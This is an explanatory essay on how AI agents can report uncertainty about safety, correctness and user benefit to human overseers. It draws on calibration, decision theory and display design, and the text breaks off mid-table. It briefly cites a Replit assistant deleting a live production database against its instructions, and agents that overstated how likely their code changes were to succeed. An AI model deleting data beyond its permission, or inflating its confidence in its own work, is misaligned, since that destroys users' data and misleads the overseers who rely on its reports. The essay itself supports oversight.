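# Reporting uncertainty about safety, correctness and user benefit from AI systems to human overseers

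## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions such as running commands, sending messages and changing files. Most people who use agents keep some control over them. An overseer is a person who can approve, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does. Overseers often have little information to judge by except what the system reports about its own uncertainty.

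Suppose an agent that manages a company's customer database proposes to delete every record older than seven years. The agent is almost sure (99%) that the command will work and fairly sure (85%) that no other program depends on the records. It can't tell (50%) whether the user who typed "clean up the old customer data" wanted the records deleted or only archived. Calling an agent sure or unsure here refers only to such percentages. An engineer now has to allow or refuse the command. The agent could show her all three figures, combine them into one, or show the combined figure and let her look up the other three. The question is which of these helps her decide well, and whether the same choice would suit a doctor or a company director.

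*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such case, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database although its instructions forbade it.

### Safety, correctness and user benefit

The engineer's three figures belong to three dimensions, where a dimension is a question about an output that the system can be unsure how to answer. Correctness is whether an answer is true, or whether an action has the effect the system describes. Safety is whether acting on the output would harm anyone or anything, including people who didn't request it. User benefit is whether the result is what this user needs.

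Safety, correctness and user benefit can each fail while the other two hold. A deletion that removes exactly the records it lists and frees the disk space the user wanted is correct and useful, but it is harmful if it destroys files that another department must keep for a tax audit. A read-only query that reports 4,000 old records when there are 40,000 is wrong but harmless, and it still helps a user who only wanted to know whether the count had passed a thousand. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "Who won the race?" A model can answer with the true winner of a race the user did not have in mind, which is correct and harmless but does not help them.

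Authorization, meaning whether the user has permitted a given action, is close to user benefit but distinct from it, since a user may be glad of a deletion he had not allowed. Rabanser and colleagues count unauthorized actions under safety. They measure safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, so a safety estimate has to cover both the chance of harm and its size. Correctness has no counterpart to this measure, because wrong answers usually aren't graded by severity.

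### When a percentage deserves belief

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for how likely a statement is to be true, so the statement has to be definite. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a general-purpose robot has to tie its uncertainty to a particular proposition and to the decision that depends on it. The robot may be unsure which object a phrase refers to, whether a movement will have its intended effect, or whether the scene has really changed.

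In machine learning, confidence is the score a system gives for how likely its output is to be right. The score may look like a probability but not match how often the system is right. Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that developers train image classifiers to give accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% does not necessarily mean a better chance of being right than a score of 95%.

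How far an overseer can use such a figure depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In Rudner and Toner's example, if a system that reads eye scans is calibrated, then eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease do show disease. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 when the output is right. Discrimination is how well a score separates good cases from bad ones, whatever its values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect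 ranking.

An example shows why an overseer needs both. An agent proposes ten deletions, five of which the user wants, and before each one it gives a probability that the user wants it. Here are three sets of probabilities it might give.

| Score | Forecasts | Deletions the user wanted | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Useful | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | Yes | 0.80 |
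| Inflated | 95% on five, 90% on five | 5 of 5, 0 of 5 | No | 1.00 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the engineer decide which deletions to stop at. The inflated score ranks all ten cases correctly, although it would mislead anyone who took it at face value. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and ranking. It is 0.25 for the flat score, 0.16 for the useful one and 0.41 for the inflated one, which makes the inflated score the worst by this measure. Yet a developer with enough past cases could correct the inflated score by reading 95% as "yes" and 90% as "no", whereas no relabelling could fix the flat score, because it is the same for every deletion.

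Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), model answers to 306 adversarial safety examples were right 76.8% of the time, but the AUROC of the models' confidence was about 0.50. That held for all 19 ways of extracting a confidence figure and for all 20 recalibrated versions. The test is narrow, with three datasets and only 30 examples that had separate sampled responses, so it does not prove that confidence scores must fail on safety questions. But developers cannot assume that a confidence signal that works on ordinary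 questions will also work on safety questions.

One system can also have both faults. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code changes and gave each a probability of success, averaging 73%, but only 35% of the changes succeeded. Agents that looked at work still in progress grew less confident, but by the same amount whether the change went on to succeed or fail.

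### Doubt that more information would remove

An overseer who sees "50%" may also want to know whether that uncertainty can be reduced. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the system does not know, and more information could reduce it.

Lin and colleagues set out a standard way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using many models that all fit the training data. The total uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of spread, in bits) of the models' averaged prediction. It equals the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part, plus a term for how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic part. For example, two models might judge whether another program reads the old records. If both answer 50%, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric.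 If one answers 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. This method is hard to apply to a language model because a company deploys only one. With a single model there is no disagreement to measure, so the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and doubt that the division suits conversational agents. Researchers disagree on what it means. When one model answers 0% and another 100%, one school sees the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty, while another sees almost none because only two candidate models remain. The estimates also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 in experiments the paper cites. Finally, the uncertainty in an ambiguous request looks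 irreducible while the wording is fixed, but an agent can reduce it by asking the user to clarify.

Vashurin and colleagues address that last difficulty by splitting aleatoric uncertainty in two. They define specification uncertainty as the expected drop in prediction error from learning what the user meant, and residual aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even then. With epistemic uncertainty, this gives three terms, each suited to a different response. A large specification term is a reason to ask the user, and a large epistemic term is a reason to improve the system's knowledge. When the residual term is large, the only way to avoid the risk is to withhold an answer. Adding the three terms together can hide ambiguity, though it does not always do so. On 1,971 questions, some ambiguous and some clear, the specification term distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.66 for one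 small model, while the sum scored 0.52, hardly better than chance. On another set, in which the researchers had deliberately damaged clear questions, the sum scored 0.74, close to the specification term's 0.78.

These kinds of doubt can arise in any of the three dimensions. The doubt behind the agent's 85% on safety is mostly epistemic, and searching the company's code for programs that read the table could settle it. To resolve its 50% on user benefit, the agent should ask the user. Telling an overseer which step would reduce the doubt is probably more useful than labeling it "aleatoric" or "epistemic", because the meaning of those labels is so unsettled.

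### Who the overseers are

A developer working with a coding agent gets approval prompts, where she decides whether to allow the agent's next action. She may have only seconds for each one. She can allow the action, refuse it or change the command, and she can usually ask the agent to check something first.

A doctor has more time and more choices. Rudner and Toner observe that a doctor would probably handle a 0.1% chance of eye disease differently from a 30% chance, though a classifier that output only the more likely label would label both patients healthy. The doctor can order further tests as well as treat, so small differences in probability matter even far below 50%.

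Security and intelligence analysts often face conflicting sources. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an analyst who must judge a threat from a source of unknown reliability, fragments of intercepted messages, or satellite pictures that look unusual but not clearly suspicious. Such an analyst usually gives the judgement to someone else to act on, and must also tell that person how uncertain it is.

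An executive deciding whether to release a system may have weeks to decide, and looks at results from thousands of cases instead of single outputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot into production, much as aircraft systems need certification. They add that if a person checks an agent's work, the agent can be helpful even when one task in ten goes wrong in ways nobody can predict, but that the same record would be unacceptable in an agent that runs alone.

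The European Union's AI Act sets out what some overseers must be able to do, and places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, those who deploy such a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must state its purpose, its expected accuracy and known circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be in a position to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Neither article requires a probability for each output, let alone separate ones for safety, correctness and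 user benefit; both treat accuracy and risk as properties of the whole system. A legal study, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Those causes would include the layout of a report. The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

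### Three candidate designs

Any report to an overseer is meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means that she accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong. There are three competing designs for such a report.

One kind of report gives component scores, a separate estimate for each dimension. The engineer sees 99% for correctness, 85% for safety and 50% for user benefit, and weighs them herself.

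Another gives a summary score, a single number, grade or colour computed from several dimensions. The score depends heavily on the computation chosen. The average of the engineer's figures is 78%, the lowest is 50%, and their product is 42%. The product would be the chance that all three conditions hold if they were independent, but they may well not be. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* warns against multiplying separately reported confidences for this reason, since one mistake about what an instruction refers to can make several estimates wrong at once. Lin and colleagues give a simple example in which two steps each succeed with probability one half, so the product is a quarter. If both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true chance that both succeed is one half when they need the same side and zero when they need opposite sides. For the database, the three percentages alone show only that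 the chance that everything is in order is between 34% and 50%. All of these summaries discard information, though that matters only where the lost detail would have changed the decision.

The remaining design shows a summary first and keeps its components available underneath. The engineer might see an amber 42% and open it to find that asking the user a short question would remove most of the doubt. In a partial version of this design, Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but report safety separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average. Seeing the components takes an extra step, and an engineer with forty prompts to clear may never take it.

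## When one number is enough, and when it is not

Decision theory gives an overseer a standard way to compare her options. For each option, she lists what could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each failure by the loss it would cause, and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected loss, the average loss per case if she took that option in many similar cases. If she wants to minimize her average loss, she picks the option with the lowest total. Once she has the totals, she no longer needs the probabilities behind them.

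Suppose the agent offers the engineer two ways to clear out the old customer data.

| | Safety | Correctness | User benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Action B | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

She counts harm as a loss of 100, and an error or a result the user doesn't need as a loss of 1 each. When several of these happen together, their losses add up. The expected loss of action A is 0.01 × 100 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.29 × 1 = 1.59. For action B it is 0.30 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.29 × 1 = 30.30. If refusing means doing the job by hand, which she counts as a loss of 5, she should allow A, and she should refuse B even if the agent offers nothing else.

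The averages don't show this, and neither do the lowest score (0.70 for both actions) and the product (0.49 for both). A and B have the same three scores in a different order, so no formula that treats the dimensions alike can distinguish them. Expected loss is also a single number, but it distinguishes A from B because it takes into account how bad each failure would be.

Expected loss is all the engineer needs if the report informs only one decision, the losses the system uses match hers, and she has no relevant information that the system lacks. The probabilities must also be calibrated, though if they aren't, the component scores are as misleading as the total.

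### Several decisions from one report

*Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* (Hullman, 2016) describes a traveller who can take either of two buses home and has a probability curve for each one's arrival time. Hullman argues that the expected arrival times are enough if the traveller only wants to know which bus will come first. Strictly, they show which bus has the shorter average wait, and the other may still be more likely to come first. To find the chance that the number 6 bus arrives within five minutes, the traveller needs more information from that bus's curve.

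The engineer, too, may want to check something before she allows or refuses an action. For action A, settling the doubt about user benefit could save at most 0.29, while removing the risk of harm could save 1.00. For action B, the figures are 0.29 and 30. The total alone doesn't show which check is worth her time. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of confidence scores that one AI component passes to another. Such a score can show that an output is risky, but often not why, or which remedy fits. The paper proposes passing along part of the model's internal state. This may help another model, but a human overseer could not read it directly.

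A system could avoid the problem by reporting one number, the expected loss, for every option, including each possible check. This works as long as the system knows all the options.

### Whose losses go into the sum

The figure of 100 for harm is a judgement about how bad harm is. A colleague who counts harm as 10 gets an expected loss of 3.30 for action B and should allow it, since refusing has a loss of 5. The two engineers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about B. Refusing B becomes the better choice once harm counts for more than about 15.7. Their disagreement doesn't matter if they have to choose between A and B, because both should choose A, as should anyone who counts harm as worse than an error.

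*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who examines photographs of skin with help from an AI model. Psoriasis may be the more likely diagnosis, but if missing a melanoma would do far more harm than an unnecessary test, the doctor may do better to follow up as though it were melanoma. Calibrated probabilities let people who weigh these harms differently make the trade-off for themselves, which they can't do if a system reports only a total, because the total already has one trade-off built in. Hullman and colleagues add that a good decision can turn out badly by chance, so finding that the patient had psoriasis would not show that the doctor was wrong to follow up.

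### What only the overseer knows

Now suppose the engineer knows that the command will run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that can't affect the real data. The loss from harm is then 1 instead of 100. The expected loss of action A falls to 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.29 = 0.60, and that of action B to 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.29 = 0.60. She can quickly calculate this from the component scores.

She can't calculate exact losses for the sandbox from the totals of 1.59 and 30.30 alone. If she knows the formula behind them, she can work out that A's loss there is between 0.02 and 1.59 and B's is between 0.30 and 2.28. These ranges are enough to allow B if the loss from refusing is 5, but not if it is 1, and they don't show whether A or B is better. If she doesn't know the formula, she can't correct the totals at all.

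An overseer may also know something about the case itself. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) starts with a person who decides using only one calibrated confidence figure. Her best policy is to act whenever the figure is above some threshold. The paper then proves that when she also uses her own judgement, there are infinitely many situations in which any policy that trusts higher figures more, other things being equal, is worse than the best one, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and her judgement is informative.

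For example, suppose an agent proposes twenty deletions. It estimates a 60% chance that the user wants each one in the first ten, considered separately, and a 40% chance for each of the other ten.

| Agent's figure | Engineer sees no objection | Engineer has doubts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 of 8 wanted | 0 of 2 wanted | 6 of 10 wanted |
| 40% | 4 of 4 wanted | 0 of 6 wanted | 4 of 10 wanted |

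The agent is perfectly calibrated, but among the deletions the engineer doesn't object to, those with the lower figure are more likely to be correct. The agent may mark down files with odd names, for example, and she recognises four of them as her own old backups. If a wrong deletion would do so much harm that she needs to be 80% sure, she should allow those four and refuse the eight that the agent rated higher. Few people would work out that policy from the figures alone.

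Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove that the problem largely goes away if the system's confidence is aligned with the person's, so that a higher figure still means a better chance once her own view is taken into account. One way to align them is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the person's confidence, which requires records of how confident overseers were before they saw the system's figure. Component scores don't solve the problem by themselves, since each can be calibrated on average and still mislead an overseer who has her own information. Knowing why the figure is low would help the engineer here.

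### What separate scores leave out

Suppose an agent reports 0.95 for safety, 0.90 for correctness and 0.80 for user benefit, and the engineer wants to know the chance that all three hold. In 100 such cases, harm occurs in 5, there is an error in 10, and the user doesn't need the result in 20. If these failures never coincide, 35 cases have a failure and 65 are fine. If they overlap as much as possible, the 5 and the 10 all fall within the 20, and 80 are fine. So the chance is between 0.65 and 0.80. If the three were independent, it would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

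In general, the upper bound is the lowest of the scores, because all the parts can't hold together more often than the least likely one does. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative. The same rule gave the range of 34% to 50% for the original database deletion.

The engineer does not need this joint probability when the losses from different failures add together. In the same 100 cases, the loss is 5 × 100 from harm, 10 × 1 from errors and 20 × 1 from unneeded results, for a total of 530, or 5.30 per case. The total does not depend on how the failures overlap, because a case with two failures contributes both losses.

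Losses from different failures can't always be added together. Suppose that any failure, or any combination of them, leads to a loss of 10 because she has to restore the database from a backup and start again. The expected loss is then 2.00 if the failures overlap fully, 3.16 if they are independent and 3.50 if they never coincide. If refusing leads to a loss of 3, she should allow the action only when the failures overlap a good deal, and she can't tell from three separate scores whether they do. In this situation the agent should estimate the chance that nothing fails and report it separately.

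### More information and the ideal reasoner

The overseer could ask for the components, the joint probability and the total. In theory she can't lose by doing so. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. He used an earlier definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one source is more informative than another if, for every decision, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows.

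Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives the best-known form of the result, which is that source P is more informative than source Q exactly when Q is a garbled version of P. Q is a garbled version of P if someone who saw only P's reports, and not the truth, could merge or randomly alter them to produce reports just like Q's. If P and Q are tables that give the probability of each report in each state of the world, the condition is PM = Q, where M is a table of garbling probabilities. Blackwell (1951) proved that garbling never makes a source more useful, and proved the converse for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general equivalence that did not require the number of possible reports to be finite.

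Anyone who has the component scores can compute their average, so the average is a garbling of the scores and adds no information to them. An ideal reasoner therefore does at least as well with the components as with their average, whatever she has to decide. But the components don't determine the chance that safety, correctness and user benefit all hold, so she may want that chance as well as the components.

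*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* gives a short proof of one case of the theorem. Its main step is that a decision maker with extra information can still choose any action she would have chosen without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information as the amount by which it lowers the smallest expected loss she can achieve. This value is never negative, for the same reason.

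The engineer's example shows how to calculate what the components are worth. Suppose half the actions that reach her are like A and half are like B. If she sees only the average of 0.80, she refuses everything, because that gives a loss of 5 per action and allowing everything gives about 15.9. If she sees the components, she can allow the As and refuse the Bs, which reduces the loss to about 3.3. The components are therefore worth about 1.7 per action to her, before counting the time she spends reading them.

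### Readers who make mistakes

People also misread what they see, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares Bayes' law, the correct rule for revising a probability, with rules that distort its result in some consistent way. Bayes' law is the only one under which more information never hurts and can always help in some decision.

In Whitmeyer's example, acting gains 20 if a statement is true and loses 30 if it is false, so acting is worthwhile only if the statement is more than 60% likely to be true. The decision maker starts at 50%. If a report justifies raising her estimate to 56%, she should still do nothing. If she overreacts and raises it to 62.5%, she will act and lose about 1.9 on average.

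Underreaction bears more directly on the choice between a summary and its components, because a reader who underreacts can do worse with a finer report even when it contains everything in the coarse one. Suppose a cautious reader moves only half as far from 50% as she should. A coarse report should take her to either 0% or 75%. When it should take her to 75%, she goes to 62.5%, which is still enough to make her act, and she gains 5 per case on average, as much as an ideal reasoner would. A finer report splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5%. When she should believe 62.5%, she believes only about 56%, so she does nothing, and her average gain drops to about 4.6.

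Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. For example, a laboratory test might justify raising a doctor's confidence from 50% to 75%. If she counts the test once herself and again through an AI recommendation that relies on it, she ends up at 90%. In their model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more capable one makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is high, having the AI assist the person is never the best arrangement. An engineer could make the same mistake with an agent's high scores for safety and correctness if both came from its reading of a single file.

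These results come from mathematical models, but experiments have shown that people misjudge even simple combinations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Practising physicians who ranked combinations of symptoms made the same kind of error 91% of the time on average. The error was less common when students chose which statement to bet on (56%) and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%).

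Tversky and Kahneman chose these cases so that the combination would sound more typical than one of its parts, and they gave no probabilities for the parts. An engineer who sees 95%, 90% and 80% has no vivid story to mislead her, so the experiments don't show that she would put the joint probability above 80%. However, they show that expertise in a subject does little to prevent this kind of error, which is a reason to have the computer calculate the joint probability. Separate scores have another drawback when each can trigger a warning, because each score adds false alarms.

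Another response is to show fewer facts and choose them well. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) argues that an algorithm should often pick out the most relevant facts of a case instead of giving a prediction, because people can check facts and combine them with their own information and preferences. In simulated decisions using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut losses by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also did better than showing all 43 features.

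For the engineer, this would mean seeing only the score that stands out and having to work out what the omission of the others implies. Guo and Spiess distinguish a sophisticated reader, who considers why the algorithm picked certain facts, from a naive one, who assumes the omitted facts match her usual expectations. They prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive readers arbitrarily badly, so they recommend designing for the naive reader.

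### Letting a formula do the adding

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. He recommended that experts choose and code the cues and that a simple formula add them up. Hospital scores and food labels are also based on this idea.

Dawes's evidence includes admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, though that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. In all five sets of judgements that Dawes tabulates, equal weights did better than the average judge. Even random weights did at least as well as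 the judges on average, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. In another of his examples, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the coded features did.

This is strong evidence against leaving the engineer to combine three scores by eye, but weaker evidence for equal weights. Dawes explains that the exact weights matter little because different weightings give similar results. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But losses of 100, 1 and 1 are far more lopsided, and for three uncorrelated dimensions with equal spread, a total with those weights has a correlation of only about 0.59 with an equally weighted one. Critics had objected that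 correlations don't reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, for which a good ranking is enough. His answer doesn't cover an engineer at an approval prompt, who often must decide whether a single action is good enough.

A formula also needs weights that people accept. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet, and the dispute that followed mixed ballistics with policy. According to Dawes, the researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the two. Policymakers chose the criteria, which were effectiveness at stopping an attacker, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The top-scoring bullet stopped attackers more effectively than the standard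 one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

Equal weights were still a value judgement. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the formula in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once. The choice of weights was less risky than it might have been, because all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have picked one of those eight. An agent's developer who gives harm a weight of 100 makes the same kind of judgement for every overseer who sees the total.

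Dawes found no study in which expert judgement beat a formula when both used the same codable inputs. That finding doesn't cover the engineer's sandbox, which isn't one of the formula's inputs. Dawes was wary of exceptions, because admitting a weak applicant for a special talent means rejecting a stronger one who might have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. But the engineer can use what she knows without abandoning the formula. If the system shows her the weights and keeps the three scores, she can lower the loss assigned to harm from 100 to 1 and have the computer recalculate the total.

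## Two quantities in one picture: combat identification and maps

An individual combat identification system is meant to stop soldiers from shooting people on their own side. A laser unit on the soldier's gun sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Enemies, civilians and friendly soldiers whose transponders have failed can't reply. When there is no reply, the device shows only that the person is unknown, and how to interpret that result depends on how reliable the device is.

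Imagine a soldier queries 100 people, half of them friends and half enemies. If 80% of the friends' transponders work, 40 friends reply. The other 10 friends and all 50 enemies come up as unknown, so an unknown person is an enemy 83% of the time. If only half the transponders work, the figure drops to 67%. The figure also depends on the share of enemies. With 80% of transponders working but only 20 enemies among the 100, it is 56%.

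Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments on such devices from a joint project of Canada's defence research agency and the University of Toronto. Participants had to engage enemies and spare friends in a simulation. The experiments tested whether people rely on the device as much as they should, and whether showing them its reliability helps.

They measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well people tell two things apart, from response bias, how ready they are to act. The hit rate is the share of enemies that participants shoot, and the false alarm rate is the share of friends they shoot. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A participant with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 2.12, and so does one with 80%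 hits and 10% false alarms. Both are equally good at telling friends from enemies, but the first is readier to shoot.

Researchers who set the share of enemies and the payoffs can calculate the best response bias and compare it with what participants do. Suppose shooting a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go. When enemies outnumber friends five to one among unknown people, as in the 83% case, a soldier should shoot only if the person's appearance favours "enemy" by at least two to one. When enemies outnumber friends two to one, the appearance has to favour "enemy" by at least five to one. Someone who applies the two-to-one standard in both cases relies too much on the less reliable device. Response bias describes a tendency over many trials, and even a participant with the ideal bias will shoot some friends.

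In the first experiment, which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009, participants had trouble estimating how reliable the device was. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about reliability did not correlate highly with reliance. Participants trusted and relied on the device appropriately once the researchers told them its true reliability. In another experiment, varying how the device was activated and what form its signal took changed participants' trust but generally not their reliance, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing reliance.

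### Where to put the reliability

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested how to display the reliability, in work published in full in 2011. They compared a pie, which showed reliability as a proportion, with a random mesh, which degraded and dimmed as reliability fell. Each appeared either in an integrated display, together with the device's signal about the target's identity, or in a separated display, apart from that signal.

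According to Bryant, the mesh increased participants' sensitivity, or their ability to tell friends from enemies, while the integrated displays made their reliance more appropriate, bringing their readiness to shoot closer to the ideal. The device's reliability contains no information about the particular person in view, so the gain from the mesh may have come from how easily participants could read it while watching the target. Bryant gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and he warns that the project's simulator, which ran on a modified video game, lacked realism.

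Later work suggests that a better layout may not help much. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of an automated aid's cues to see whether people would combine the aid's judgement with their own more effectively. As the title indicates, the format had no effect on how much people depended on the aid.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29 of them. A figure walked towards the soldier, who had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some blocks of trials the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In others they also saw a threat estimate above the box, shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots on a scale from "100% friendly"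 to "100% enemy". The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

There was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate. Distance mattered more. Soldiers misjudged about 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started near. The estimates did have an effect when the camouflage was clear but the figure started far away. With the box alone, soldiers were wrong in about 18% of their "enemy" judgements and 38% of their "friendly" ones, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to a trained caution about shooting friends. With the ten dots, they were wrong in 33% and 37%. Gardony and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see well. But more reliance on a display isn't an improvement in itself, and here the gap narrowed because soldiers made more wrong "enemy" judgements, the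 kind of mistake that can kill a friend. The ranges of uncertainty around 18% and 33% overlap, so the true change may be small.

### Close together or kept apart

Well before these experiments, Wickens and Carswell set out a general rule for such displays in *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995). A display should show pieces of information close together if a person has to combine them in a single task, and keep a piece apart if she has to judge it alone. A shared colour or a shared object can also make two readings look close. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) had already applied the principle to displays of aircraft stalls, looking at the effects of both space and colour. A pilot has to combine several readings, such as the aircraft's speed and how steeply it is banked, to judge whether it is about to stall.

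The combat experiment fits the principle. A soldier needs to know the device's reliability only to interpret its signal, so the two should be shown together.

Under the principle, the right way to display safety, correctness and user benefit depends on what the engineer is using the scores for. To decide whether to allow a deletion, she weighs all three, which favours one integrated display. To decide what to check first, she needs to see each score alone. If her company forbids any action with a safety score below 90%, she has to read the safety score without being influenced by the other two, which favours displaying it separately.

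An integrated display also has to combine the scores in the right way. A radar chart, for instance, plots each score on its own axis from a common centre and joins the points into a shape. With three scores a, b and c, the area of the triangle is proportional to ab + bc + ca. Actions A and B from the previous section have the same three scores with safety and correctness swapped, so their triangles are mirror images with the same area, although B's expected loss is about nineteen times A's. An engineer who judges by the triangle's size or general shape would make the same mistake as one who looks at the average score.

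A stacked bar of expected losses would do better. A's bar would have segments of 1.00, 0.30 and 0.29, and B's would have segments of 30.00, 0.01 and 0.29. The total length shows whether to allow the action, and the longest segment shows where a check could reduce the expected loss most. But the engineer would have to accept the weights used to calculate the losses, and she could barely see the smaller segments on a scale long enough for B.

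### Maps that merge values as doubt grows

Mapmakers face a similar problem when they show a quantity and its uncertainty in the same place. A common solution is a bivariate map, which might use hue for the value and paleness for the uncertainty. With eight levels of value and four of uncertainty, the reader has to distinguish 32 colours. Correll, Moritz and Heer point out in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* that such maps can be hard to interpret and that the two visual features can interfere with each other. For example, a very pale red and a very pale orange look much alike.

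Their alternative drops distinctions between values where the data are too uncertain to support them. The R program *Variance suppressing uncertainty palette* is an example. At the lowest level of uncertainty, it divides the range of values into equal bins, each with its own colour. At each higher level it halves the number of bins, until only one is left. A merged bin takes the colour from the middle of its range, and the program makes the colours greyer and lighter as uncertainty rises. With four levels of uncertainty there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 colours, instead of the 32 needed to keep eight bins at every level.

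The table shows which bin four values fall into, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Uncertainty | Bins | Value 0.45 | Value 0.55 | Value 0.70 | Value 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 4th | 5th | 6th | 8th |
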